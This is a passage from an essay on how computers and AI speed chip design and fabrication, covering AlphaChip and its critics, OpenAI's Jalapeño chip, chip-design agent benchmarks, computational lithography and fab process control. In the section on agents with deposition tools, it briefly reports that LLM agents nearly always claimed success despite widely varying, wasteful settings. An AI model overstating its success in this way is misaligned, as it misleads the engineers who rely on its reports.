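That objection is fair if the question is who deserves the credit, but Yudkowsky was asking what would happen if one part became faster, and waiting times affect the answer. Intel's designers also often sent their work to the large clusters in the evening, so that they could see in the morning which tests had failed. A sleeping designer gains nothing if the tests finish at midnight instead of at six. Faster computers help again only when the wait becomes short enough to fit several rounds into one working day. Process engineers often have to wait for real wafers, and a faster simulation does not shorten the months that a wafer can spend in the factory.

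## Computers in chip design

Harris expected computers from ten years in the future to make Intel's design cycles hundreds of times faster. If computers speed up their own development, they are likely to do so in design, because almost all of the work already happens on computers. Chip designers produce a file that gives the shape of every feature on every layer, and the factory makes its masks from that file.

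### From idea to layout

One small part of an AI chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers on each clock tick and adds the result to a running total.

Engineers start with the chip's architecture, deciding how many of these units it will have, how much memory to put beside them and how data will travel between the two. They compare the options on a simulator, a program that imitates the planned chip closely enough to estimate how fast it would run real software.

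Engineers then describe the unit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Most of this code is at the register-transfer level (RTL), meaning it specifies what the circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. The multiply-and-add unit takes about one line. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,843 to 31,884 lines for seven complete designs that run small language models.

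Logic synthesis software turns the code into a netlist, which is a list of standard cells and the connections between them. The single line becomes several hundred logic gates. Many circuits would produce the same outputs, and the software chooses one based on whether the designer wants the unit to be small, fast or low-power.

Placement and routing software then works out where everything goes. It starts with the macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays, and fits the standard cells into the remaining space. Next it adds the power supply and a branching network that carries the clock signal to every part of the chip at nearly the same moment. It adds the signal wires last. Where too many wires need to pass through the same spot, the layout is congested and some have to take detours. Space can be very tight. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*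 (Nova-Silicon Team, 2026) describes an industrial design with over 230,000 components, in which 99 macros fill 71% of an L-shaped area.

Timing software checks whether each signal gets through its chain of gates and wires before the next tick:

slack = time allowed − time taken

At a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, a signal is allowed about 1,000 picoseconds. If it takes 1,050 picoseconds, its slack is −50 picoseconds, and the chip will make errors at that speed. The worst slack on the chip therefore limits its clock speed. When the worst slack is negative, engineers move cells, substitute stronger ones or rewrite the code, and then repeat the later steps. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial software takes many hours, and sometimes over a day, to evaluate a single layout.

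Throughout the project, engineers verify that the circuit computes the right thing. They simulate the design and compare its output with a trusted reference. They cannot test every case. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. So engineers combine selected tests with formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that certain errors cannot occur.

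Verification is probably the largest part of chip design. In the presentation *Accelerating Design Verification with AI Agents*, the startup ChipAgents claims that its product saves 90% of verification time, or 49.5% of total project time, which implies that verification takes up 55% of the project. The savings are a sales claim, but the company has no obvious reason to misstate verification's share of the work.

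Nobody could design a chip like the B200 entirely by hand. An engineer placing its 208 billion transistors at one per second, without a break, would need about 6,600 years. Much of a chip consists of repeated blocks that can be copied, but the blocks affect each other. Moving one changes the length of its wires, which changes the timing of other parts of the chip. There are about 10²⁹³ ways to arrange 100 macros on a grid of 900 squares with no more than one in each square.

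### What the computer replaced

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Its designers drew the layout by hand at hundreds of times its real size. Technicians cut the pattern into sheets of red film with knives, and a camera shrank it to make the masks.

Software took over chip design in stages. In the 1970s, circuit simulators such as SPICE, from the University of California, Berkeley, began to replace test circuits that engineers wired together from separate parts. In the 1980s and 1990s, hardware description languages replaced drawings of gates, and synthesis software began to choose the gates. Designers went from working with transistors to working with gates, and then with lines of code.

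Placement has the longest history of automation. Mirhoseini and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when programs divided the circuit and the chip into smaller and smaller pieces until each piece was easy to solve. These programs were fast, but a bad early division could ruin the whole layout. In the 1980s, many designers adopted simulated annealing, which borrows its name from the slow cooling of metals. The program makes a random change, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps every change that lowers the cost of the layout, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

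e^(−Δ/*T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", starts high and gradually falls. Accepting some bad moves early on helps the program to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout. Annealing gave good results but was too slow for the larger circuits of the 1990s. Many later programs treat placement as a physics problem, in which blocks repel each other like electric charges while their wires pull them together.

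The B200 has about 90 million times as many transistors as the 4004, and no company could have hired enough draftsmen to lay them out by hand. This growth therefore required computers, and faster computers helped sustain it, but this history doesn't show that they accelerated it.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

In the best-known attempt to add machine learning to this work, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google trained a program, later named AlphaChip, by reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely.

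AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30, and places the macros one at a time. It starts with the largest, because a large macro placed late may not fit anywhere. At each step, a neural network receives the netlist, the layout so far and the next macro. It rules out squares that are already too full and assigns a probability to each of the others. After all the macros are placed, a simpler method arranges the standard cells, which the program has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections between clusters as springs that pull them together and makes overlapping clusters push each other apart.

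The network gets its score only at the end of this process. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) blames the lack of earlier rewards for AlphaChip's need to try so many layouts. Reinforcement learning takes hundreds of thousands of examples, so a check that lasts several hours is out of the question. AlphaChip uses a rough substitute that ideally takes milliseconds. It estimates the length of each wire as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points that the wire joins:

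length ≈ (largest *x* − smallest *x*) + (largest *y* − smallest *y*)

It then combines the total wire length with an estimate of congestion. The version that outside researchers later tested also includes density. It minimizes wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion, with each term normalized separately.

AlphaChip can learn from earlier chips, while annealing starts afresh on each one. Google's researchers found that on one open-source processor, a network with no earlier training took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six. They said their method's results were as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed several weeks per block with the existing software.

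### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested that description in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. The updated version, with results up to November 2025, compares AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an academic program called RePlAce, a commercial program from Cadence and human experts. Cheng and colleagues completed every layout with the same commercial software so that they could compare the final wiring and timing instead of AlphaChip's own score.

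They also improved the annealing with a technique that dates from 1994. Eighty copies of the program run side by side, and at regular intervals the best eight replace the rest. This produced scores up to 26% better than those of their earlier annealing program, with a quarter of the processors.

The results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores, in a 7-nanometer design kit were:

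| Placed by | Total wire length | Worst slack | Highest clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google on earlier blocks | 8.9 m | −201 ps | 0.95 GHz |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | −120 ps | 1.03 GHz |
| Cadence's program | 6.1 m | −111 ps | 1.04 GHz |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | −89 ps | 1.06 GHz |

The clock speeds can be calculated from the slack. The target was 850 picoseconds per tick, so a layout that misses it by 201 picoseconds needs 1,051 per tick. By this measure, the experts' layout would run about 12% faster than AlphaChip's.

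AlphaChip did better in other tests. On a smaller processor at 45 nanometers, its worst slack equaled the experts', and it beat annealing on total negative slack in six of nine cases. But annealing produced shorter wires in seven of the nine, and the experts did better than AlphaChip overall in five of the six cases with large designs. AlphaChip also used by far the most computing time. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometers, it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's program.

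AlphaChip's score may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 of its layouts by that score and by their final quality. The rankings' agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst slack, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So among layouts that are already good, a better score hardly predicts a faster chip.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied from Google's side to an earlier version of the study. They objected that the critics had removed AlphaChip's main advantage by not training it on earlier blocks. They also said the critics had used too little computing power, stopped the training too soon and tested it on old manufacturing processes of 45 and 12 nanometers.

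The update deals with most of these objections. It uses the network that Google trained, doubles the recommended amount of training and adds 7-nanometer designs. But it still uses half as many graphics processors and half as many programs to gather experience as Google did. Cheng and colleagues quote Google's publications to argue that this slows training without making the result worse.

Goldie and colleagues also report that AlphaChip produced 10 of the layouts in Google's TPU v5e chip, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. In a blind test inside Google in 2020, they report, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. Software licenses forbid them to publish such comparisons in detail. Outsiders can't check the results on Google's blocks, because Google has not released all the data. As of November 2025,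 Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by anyone else.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini built AlphaChip. Andrew Kahng helped write RePlAce, and another prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

Both may also be right about their own cases. AlphaChip may well work on Google's chips, where it has learned from similar blocks. Google seems to have little reason to accept inferior layouts in a multibillion-dollar product just to support a research paper. But the public tests, the only ones outsiders can examine, don't show that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives.

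The dispute over AlphaChip is bitter, but it has limited bearing on whether computers speed up their own development, because everything tested, apart from the human experts, is a computer program. Without AlphaChip, Google would use another program, and its chips would probably have somewhat longer wires and take more weeks of engineers' time.

### AlphaEvolve's circuit change

In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google's engineers gave it the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit that helps a TPU multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code to remove some bits the circuit didn't need. The TPU's designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google adopted it for an upcoming chip.

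The circuit was already highly optimized, so finding anything to remove was an achievement. But DeepMind's report notes that the synthesis software, which runs later in the design flow, had independently identified the same waste. The change therefore probably made little or no difference to the size of the finished chip. It shows that a language model can find improvements in working hardware code, but it is not evidence of faster hardware progress.

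### Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) makes a much larger claim about Jalapeño, its first chip, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom to run trained language models. It says the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip of this type. OpenAI attributes the speed to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise in turning a design into silicon, and its use of its own models in "parts of the design and optimization process".

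Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures differ mainly in where they start. The nine-month count starts in February 2025, but Shan and colleagues say that design work began in mid-2024. OpenAI presumably doesn't count those early months as design. Even 16 months is very fast for a new team, and Shan and colleagues take it as evidence that AI speeds up chip design.

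The nine-month timetable alone can't show how much AI sped up the work, because nobody knows how long the same team would have needed without it. If the team would have needed 12 months, AI made the work a third faster, but if it would have needed ten, the gain was only 11%. OpenAI has published nothing that would distinguish between these cases.

Several other things helped. Broadcom had designed many chips before. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, was an experienced chip designer who had coauthored the 2020 AlphaChip paper with Mirhoseini. The chip did not have to run older software, so the team could leave out much complexity. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally good team.

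OpenAI says that AI help reduced the area of the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits by 10%, and the area of the circuits that apply one instruction to many numbers at once by 8%. These circuits share the chip with memory, wiring and other parts. If they took up half of it, the whole chip would shrink by 4–5%. That would be a useful reduction, close to the 6% that TSMC expects from the step between its A14 and A13 nodes. But OpenAI has not said how good the original circuits were, and circuits that have not yet been optimized are easier to shrink.

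All of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models it is praising. It also invited Shan and colleagues to its laboratory and supplied their performance numbers, though they watched the tests there. But AI may now be able to do more than Jalapeño suggests, because OpenAI finished the design in November 2025 and any help came from models that are now more than a year old.

### Autonomous design in late 2026

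Engineers can also hand whole design tasks to AI agents, which write code, run the design software, read its reports and try again. In October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents released a benchmark for such agents. The best agent, based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. According to Wang and colleagues, ChipAgents' benchmark, Build-A-Chip-Bench, covers the design process from a description of the chip's workload to a fully wired layout.

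AI does far better on small exercises. In an announcement published by I-Connect007, ChipAgents said its agent had solved 152 of 156 short Verilog problems, or 97.4%. A complete chip is much harder, partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of five steps right 70% of the time would get all five right only 17% of the time. The benchmark's score may not be a simple success rate, but the calculation shows how an agent can do fairly well on each step and still score low overall.

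In *AIChipBench*, Wang and colleagues asked four leading agents to write RTL for chips that run small language models, and the best scored about 25 out of 100. Much of the difficulty came from values that the chip stores and uses again later. For example, if the circuit saves a result while the next unit is busy and then saves it again, the current output word is still correct, but the memory contains an extra entry. In one deliberately faulty design, the memory was wrong from the second step but the output word was wrong only from the sixth, so a short test of the output would have missed the fault.

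The agents' success rates were 25 to 47 percentage points higher when they were told exactly where the stored values first went wrong than when they received feedback on the output alone. The time per successful design also fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. However, when Wang and colleagues retested 69 designs that had passed the tests, 45 failed under the new conditions. A single factory run of a faulty chip can waste months, so a company would have to check such designs much more thoroughly before sending them to be made.

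*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 33 tasks that went from a specification to a physical layout. Only 25% of the digital circuits and 35% of the analog circuits they submitted met the requirements. The agents often failed to foresee how a choice at one stage would affect another, or lost a good design while trying to improve it.

On the L-shaped industrial design, the Nova-Silicon Team scored an engineer's earlier layout 92 out of 100, based on congestion, timing, wire length and free space. The best general-purpose agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 31, and the team's specialized system averaged 58. The comparison covers only one design and one human layout, and the team wrote the rules used to score its own system. Still, the scoring rules alone are unlikely to explain the 61-point gap between the engineer and the general-purpose agent.

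Companies that sell design software describe their agents more confidently. Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026) reports that Cadence's agent uses Nvidia's models. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialized agents that Synopsys plans to make generally available by the end of the year. Siemens offers agents that perform "verification and fixes while engineers sleep", according to a headline from Design & Reuse's *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents*. These agents would work overnight, when Intel's designers used to leave tests running.

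The agents have not replaced the older software. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) compares the three companies' products and notes that they "all answer to older tools". OpenAI and Synopsys are taking the same approach with a joint model that will operate existing design programs (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). This makes sense because a language model cannot reliably calculate the timing of millions of paths by itself, whereas the existing software does it well. The agents mainly save time for the people who used to run that software.

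Nvidia says that engineering time increasingly limits chip design, though it made this claim while promoting one of its own models for writing RTL. It also designs chips with AI tools, supplies models to the companies that sell those tools, and helped create the benchmark. Quartz (2026) reports that ChipAgents has raised $134 million in its current series of funding, with the chip companies Micron and MediaTek among its investors. Its chief executive declined to say whether Nvidia is another. These commercial interests make the low benchmark score more credible, since the companies that published it would rather sell agents that score well. But the companies also benefit from a test that leaves plenty of room for future products to improve.

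The most ambitious plan comes from Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after their work on AlphaChip. They want AI to design better chips and those chips to train better AI, which would then design the next chips. In their 2020 paper, they already expected a "symbiotic relationship between hardware and AI". But each new chip must still be manufactured, and better design software does little to shorten that step.

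Even Nvidia is still some way from fully automating chip design. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that Bill Dally, its chief scientist, dreams of asking an AI model to design a new graphics processor and going skiing for a couple of days while it works.

### Design within the limits of the process

Design software contradicts the idea that computers contribute to their own improvement only through the search for materials, because without it nobody could use most of the transistors that better materials and machines have made possible. It doesn't contradict premise (2) as worded, which is narrower and covers only how computers help materials science.

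This weakens the argument for (3), which now also needs a reason why better design can't speed up progress by much. The main candidate is the manufacturing process, which designers receive as a set of rules about which transistors are available, how thin wires may be and how close together they may run. Goldie and colleagues mention that below 10 nanometers, factories often print a layer in several exposures, and wiring then becomes congested at lower densities. A better placement program can work around this limit but can't remove it.

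Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin show how much freedom designers still have within a given manufacturing process, because TSMC makes the main dies of both chips on the same one. At their peak, Jalapeño's revised version performs about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, and Rubin performs between 15 and 19 trillion, depending on its power setting. Jalapeño's new team, which had AI help, therefore reached a peak efficiency fairly close to that of Nvidia's team, the most experienced in the industry.

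In actual use the gap can be wider. Shan and colleagues report tests in which Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than Rubin had in its first published results, partly because Jalapeño moves less data. The revised version of Jalapeño also improves performance per watt by about 25% over the first, without a new generation of transistors. Such gains are useful, but many of them can be made only once, like the earlier gains from specialization.

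## Computers in the chip factory

In a chip factory, computers predict what each machine will do to a wafer, look for defects, adjust the machines, and redraw the shapes in a finished design so that they print correctly. This work is separate from chip design and the search for new materials.

### Patterns finer than the light

Light spreads out as it passes through the narrow openings in a mask, and finer patterns spread it more. The lens misses some of the spread light, so the image on the wafer is blurred. Engineers measure the finest printable pattern by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of equal lines and gaps:

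smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × *λ* / NA

Here *λ* is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else about the process. The best machines of the generation before extreme ultraviolet use light of 193 nanometers and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a *k*₁ of about 0.28, they can print

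0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit of *k*₁, which follows from the geometry of the light beams. A row of lines with pitch *p* splits the light into separate beams, and the sines of the angles of neighboring beams differ by *λ*/*p*. The lens must catch at least two neighboring beams to form an image of the lines. If the light hits the mask head-on, one beam passes through the middle of the lens and the next must fall within its edge, so *λ*/*p* can't exceed NA and *k*₁ can't go below 0.5. If the light arrives at a slant, the two beams can pass through opposite edges of the lens, which allows *λ*/*p* to reach twice NA and *k*₁ to fall to 0.25. Slanting the light therefore halves the finest pitch without changing the wavelength, lens or materials.

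But light that suits one pitch tends to print others badly, and corners and line ends print rounded or too short. Optical proximity correction compensates by changing the shapes on the mask so that they print closer to the intended design. Software first cuts the outline of every shape into short segments. It then simulates how light passes through the mask and how the resist responds to predict the outline on the wafer. At each segment it measures the edge placement error, the distance between the predicted edge and the intended one, and shifts the segment to reduce it. If a line would print 10 nanometers too short, the software lengthens it on the mask. Every shift also changes the light that reaches neighboring shapes, so the software repeats the simulation and shifts until the errors are small.

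The software also places thin bars beside isolated lines. The bars are too narrow to print, but they make the image of an isolated line more like that of a line in a dense row. Finally, the software checks that the pattern still prints when the focus or exposure is slightly off. Its models have to match a real process, so engineers calibrate them with data from the machines and from test wafers, according to ASML's *Computational lithography*.

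For about a decade, much of the reduction in the size of chip features came from these methods. *From 120 to 32 nm CMOS technology* (Trouiller, 2006) describes how the wavelength of the light stayed at 193 nanometers from the 120-nanometer node to the 32-nanometer one. *Review of computational lithography modeling* (Lai, 2012) reports that the numerical aperture of the lens at IBM rose by 29% for the 45-nanometer node, by 8% for the 32-nanometer node and not at all for the next. Each node was then supposed to shrink lengths by about 30%, but an 8% increase in numerical aperture shrinks them by only 7%. Lai, who worked at IBM, calls computational techniques the dominant driving force at 32 and 22 nanometers.

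Lai also put the practical limit of *k*₁ for manufacturing at 0.4, which gives a half-pitch of 57 nanometers on the same machine. Going from 0.4 to 0.28 fits twice as many features into the same area. This counts against premise (1), because the gain requires no new material. But the gain isn't all due to computation, because *k*₁ also depends on the resist, and Lai counts slanted light as a computational technique although it needs hardware. According to ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, the company's current 193-nanometer machines shape the light with 4,000 separately controlled mirrors.

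The formula also shows a limit that computation can't overcome. At a *k*₁ of 0.25, the half-pitch is 36 nanometers, and that machine can't print a finer row of lines in one exposure. To print finer lines, a factory has to split the pattern among several masks, using software to decide which mask each shape goes on, or buy a machine with a shorter wavelength.

### The cost of computing a mask

In Lai's 2012 figures, software corrects about 150 billion segments per chip. A typical set of masks can now take 30 million hours of processor time or more, according to ICT Business' *AMD Achieves First TSMC N2 Product Silicon Milestone*, and a leading manufacturer uses tens of billions of hours a year. Thirty million hours is 3,400 years of work for one processor, or a month for 40,000 processors.

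The computing needed to design masks keeps growing. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia and imec, lists several reasons. Chips have more shapes, and many layers need several masks. Small errors that could be left out of older models now spoil the print. In extreme-ultraviolet machines, light strikes the mask at an angle, so the thickness of the mask pattern casts shadows, and the software also has to allow for the random arrival of photons. Factories increasingly want masks with curved outlines, which print better, but calculating the ideal curved mask typically takes about ten times as much computing as ordinary correction. The paper adds that improvements in transistors have not kept up with these needs. Much of the help from computers here is therefore a sustaining contribution, because manufacturers need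 faster computers just to finish each generation's masks on time.

Graphics processors can do the work much faster, but only if they do nearly all of it. Simulating the light often takes half of the running time, so even an infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed. The rest is mostly geometry, such as finding where the edges of two shapes cross. Graphics processors are poorly suited to this because neighboring calculations take different paths through the program. Nvidia rewrote these steps for its software library, cuLitho. The operations that combine and compare shapes now run 34 times as fast on average, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the whole job runs up to 57 times as fast as on ordinary processors. In 2024 Nvidia and TSMC measured speedups of 45 times for curved masks and nearly 60 times for conventional ones, and Nvidia said that 350 of its systems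 could replace 40,000 ordinary ones.

The latest figures from actual use are much lower. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that cuLitho improves cost-effectiveness or cycle time at TSMC by 20–50% for the same cost of ownership. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, but price is the most likely reason. If a machine is 57 times as fast as another and costs 40 times as much, a fixed budget buys only about 1.4 times the computing. The lower figure matters more for the pace of hardware progress, because a manufacturer could always have bought more of the old processors. If a set of masks takes a month to compute, the improvement saves perhaps a week or two.

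A manufacturer can also use the extra computing capacity to make better masks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a small part of what they had freed up to correct the mask at several focus settings instead of one. When Imec printed the patterns on wafers, the process window, which is the range of focus and exposure within which the pattern prints acceptably, grew by 35%, and edge placement improved by 19%. Nvidia sells the processors and so has an interest in the result, but this is stronger evidence than a speed comparison because the improvements were measured on printed wafers.

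### Simulation, inspection and control

Process simulation predicts the results of etching and deposition, as optical models do for printing. To simulate the etching of a hole, a program tracks the hole's surface, calculates how many ions and reactive molecules reach each part of it, and moves the surface accordingly. The bottom of a deep hole gets fewer particles because the walls shade it, though some arrive after bouncing off the sides. One such simulation takes under ten minutes on 16 processor cores. The same experiment on a real wafer costs over a thousand dollars for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy.

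Simulation mainly reduces the number of wafers used for testing. Lai reports that for IBM's 32- and 22-nanometer memory cells, a carefully built model predicted the printed shapes correctly on the first attempt, avoiding rounds of correction and retesting. Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, describes a similar use for memory chips in *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield*. The company adjusts a simulation until it matches a real process, then uses it with machine learning to trace recurring faults with fewer experiments on wafers.

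Inspection also saves wafers by catching faults early. Suppose a faulty machine processes 50 wafers an hour. The fault affects 100 wafers if inspection reveals it after two hours, but 72,000 if it only shows up two months later, when finished chips fail their electrical tests. Inspection machines also flag many harmless marks, which somebody has to sort from the real defects. TSMC now uses image-recognition models for this. Nvidia says the models detect nanometer-sized defects better and need less relabeling and retraining when the process changes, but it gives no figures. *SemiFA* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that combine images of a defect with data from the machines to write a failure report.

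The machines drift as parts wear and residue builds up on the chamber walls, so the same settings produce a slightly different film each week. Factories correct for this with run-to-run control, which adjusts the settings after each batch. Suppose a machine deposits 2 nanometers of film a second and the target is 100 nanometers, so the controller sets the run to 50 seconds. The film comes out at 96 nanometers, which implies a rate of 1.92 nanometers a second. The controller usually corrects only part of the error, because some of it is chance. If it averages the old estimate and the new measurement, it gets a rate of 1.96 and sets the next run to 51 seconds. The controller can also lengthen an etch if an earlier step left the film too thick.

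With one setting this is simple arithmetic, but a modern etching machine can have dozens or hundreds of temperature settings that affect each other. *AI-Driven Run-to-Run Intelligent Process Optimization* (2026), from the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, describes a controller that the Chinese equipment maker AMEC has built for such machines. The controller uses a model that combines physics with past recipes and wafer measurements to predict the result of any group of settings. A reinforcement-learning program tries out settings on this model and recommends the best, and the next real batch provides data to correct the model. Dozens of production lines use the system. The commission reports that the system has cut tuning from weeks or months to seconds, improved the uniformity of etching by more than 50% on average and reduced by 30–50% the share of wafers that need rework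 because of poor control.

These are promotional figures from a guide that encourages companies to adopt AI. The search time, given in seconds, covers only the search on the model, and AMEC still needs wafers to build the model and check its recommendations. The lower rework rate is a better measure of the benefit to a factory, but that benefit depends on how much rework there was before. If 2% of wafers needed rework before, between 1% and 1.4% would need it now.

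TSMC has a larger version of the same problem. It uses machine learning to find the important signals among hundreds of thousands of process parameters across thousands of steps. Nvidia says this has significantly reduced variation.

Premise (2) is false for computers in the factory. The argument's definition of materials science includes processing, and these computers run the controllers that produce the desired properties in an already familiar material.

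### Engineers against algorithms

Engineers have to find a recipe before a controller can hold it steady, and they still search for it largely by hand. They typically test around a hundred combinations of pressure, power, gas flow and temperature, out of possibly many trillions. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Lam Research, describes a contest to test whether algorithms could find a recipe at lower cost.

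The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings and got back a picture of the hole's profile and six measurements, such as its width at the top and at its widest point. All six measurements had to meet the target. The contest used a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair comparison and would have cost too much. Each recipe cost a player $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, in line with real costs, and the player who met the target at the lowest cost won. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of success.

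Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They usually tried four recipes at a time and almost always changed only one or two settings from one recipe to the next. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to satisfy all six measurements at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000.

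The algorithms were three kinds of Bayesian optimization. Each builds a statistical model from the results so far, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested recipe. It then picks the next recipe by balancing how promising the prediction is against how uncertain it is. The programs started with 32 random recipes and then chose one at a time. If the random recipes counted as a single batch, they cost $33,000, almost a third of the expert's total cost. Kanarik and colleagues ran each program 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the expert. They let one of the other attempts continue until it succeeded, which cost $739,000.

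They then let the expert start and the algorithm finish. The algorithm worked from the expert's results instead of random recipes, and searched a range of settings that the expert had narrowed. The algorithms still lost more often than they won if the handover came very early, and if it came late, the expert had already spent too much. With the handover at the best point in between, the best algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, about half the cost of the expert alone.

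Engineers have the advantage at the start because they know roughly what pressure or oxygen does to a hole. They can skip most of the 11-dimensional space of recipes, almost all of which is useless, while an untrained program has to pay for experiments to learn this. Narrowing the range alone raised the odds of a random recipe succeeding about 90-fold. Near the target, general knowledge no longer helps much, because the six measurements depend on the settings in complicated ways. An engineer who changes one or two settings tends to fix one measurement and spoil another. The algorithm can change all 11 together, and by then it has relevant data to learn from.

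The contest covered one simulated step, and the result depends on the particular expert and algorithm. The programs had no access to the pictures and no training on earlier processes. More important for the pace of progress, the contest measured cost rather than time. For $10,000, an engineer could run two batches of four recipes, while an algorithm could run five batches of one. At four recipes a batch, the expert's $105,000 paid for 21 batches. Suppose the expert had spent $25,000, or five batches, before the handover. The remaining $27,000 would have paid for about 13 more batches of one recipe, making 18 in all. If a batch of one takes the laboratory as long as a batch of four, halving the cost would have saved only about a seventh of the time.

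Someone could defend premise (2) by pointing out that this was a search, but the players were searching for machine settings, not a new material. The material was silicon dioxide, which chipmakers have etched since the 1950s. Harris had assumed that faster computers would do nothing for process development. He was probably too pessimistic, though a factor of two in the cost of a simulated step is far smaller than the factor of hundreds he expected in design.

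### Agents on virtual and real tools

Kanarik and colleagues expected algorithms with some of the engineers' knowledge to take over earlier. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) addresses the same kind of etching problem with a model that adapts to a new target from a few examples, and uses similar measurements to evaluate the results. Language models add another kind of knowledge, because they are trained on textbooks and can be given manuals to search.

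In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to write recipes for mask correction, a job normally done by engineers. Such a recipe contains a few dozen general settings and sometimes thousands of lines of special rules for patterns that print badly. The agent reads the simulated errors, edits the recipe, runs a commercial correction program and records notes for the next attempt. It had ten runs for each of 20 small test layouts. It cut the average worst edge error from 18.3 nanometers to 5.4 on the layer that forms the transistors' gates, and from 22.1 to 15.7 on the lowest layer of wiring. Bayesian optimization reduced these errors only to 17.9 and 21.8.

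This reverses the result of the etching contest, in which the algorithms needed a human to start them off. But the comparison favors the agent, because it could add rules for individual trouble spots, while Bayesian optimization could only tune settings that somebody had chosen beforehand. All the trials were simulations on layouts from a free 45-nanometer design kit, so the agent never had to handle machine drift or differences between wafers.

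Agents are less dependable on a simulated deposition machine. In *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), they had to choose how long to expose a surface to each of the two gases in atomic layer deposition. They nearly always reported success, and the film grew at close to the right rate, but the exposure times varied widely between runs that began identically. Each reaction stops by itself, so a needlessly long exposure produces almost the same film as an ideal one, but in a factory it would waste gas and time on every wafer.

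There is less evidence from real machines. In November 2026 MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* reported that an AI agent at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had steered an X-ray beam across a chip and found the boundary between two regions, using live images to choose where to look next. Visiting researchers often spend much of their limited time at such instruments finding the right spot. *AI and the future of epitaxy* (Bastiman and Lorente, 2026) describes a year of trials on working crystal-growth machines at a Berlin institute. Its main complaint is that data sat in separate systems with inconsistent units, and that much of the know-how existed only in the heads of experienced operators, where a language model couldn't use it. This is believable, even though Bastiman and Lorente work for the company that sells the software.

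Large companies have mostly announced plans. The Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron is adopting Nvidia's software for agents and robots, according to Evertiq's *Tokyo Electron, Nvidia expand collaboration for agentic AI, robotics* (2026). The memory maker SK hynix is working with Nvidia toward "fully autonomous fab operations". AMEC's controller already runs in production and relies on small models built for particular machines.

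### What still needs a wafer

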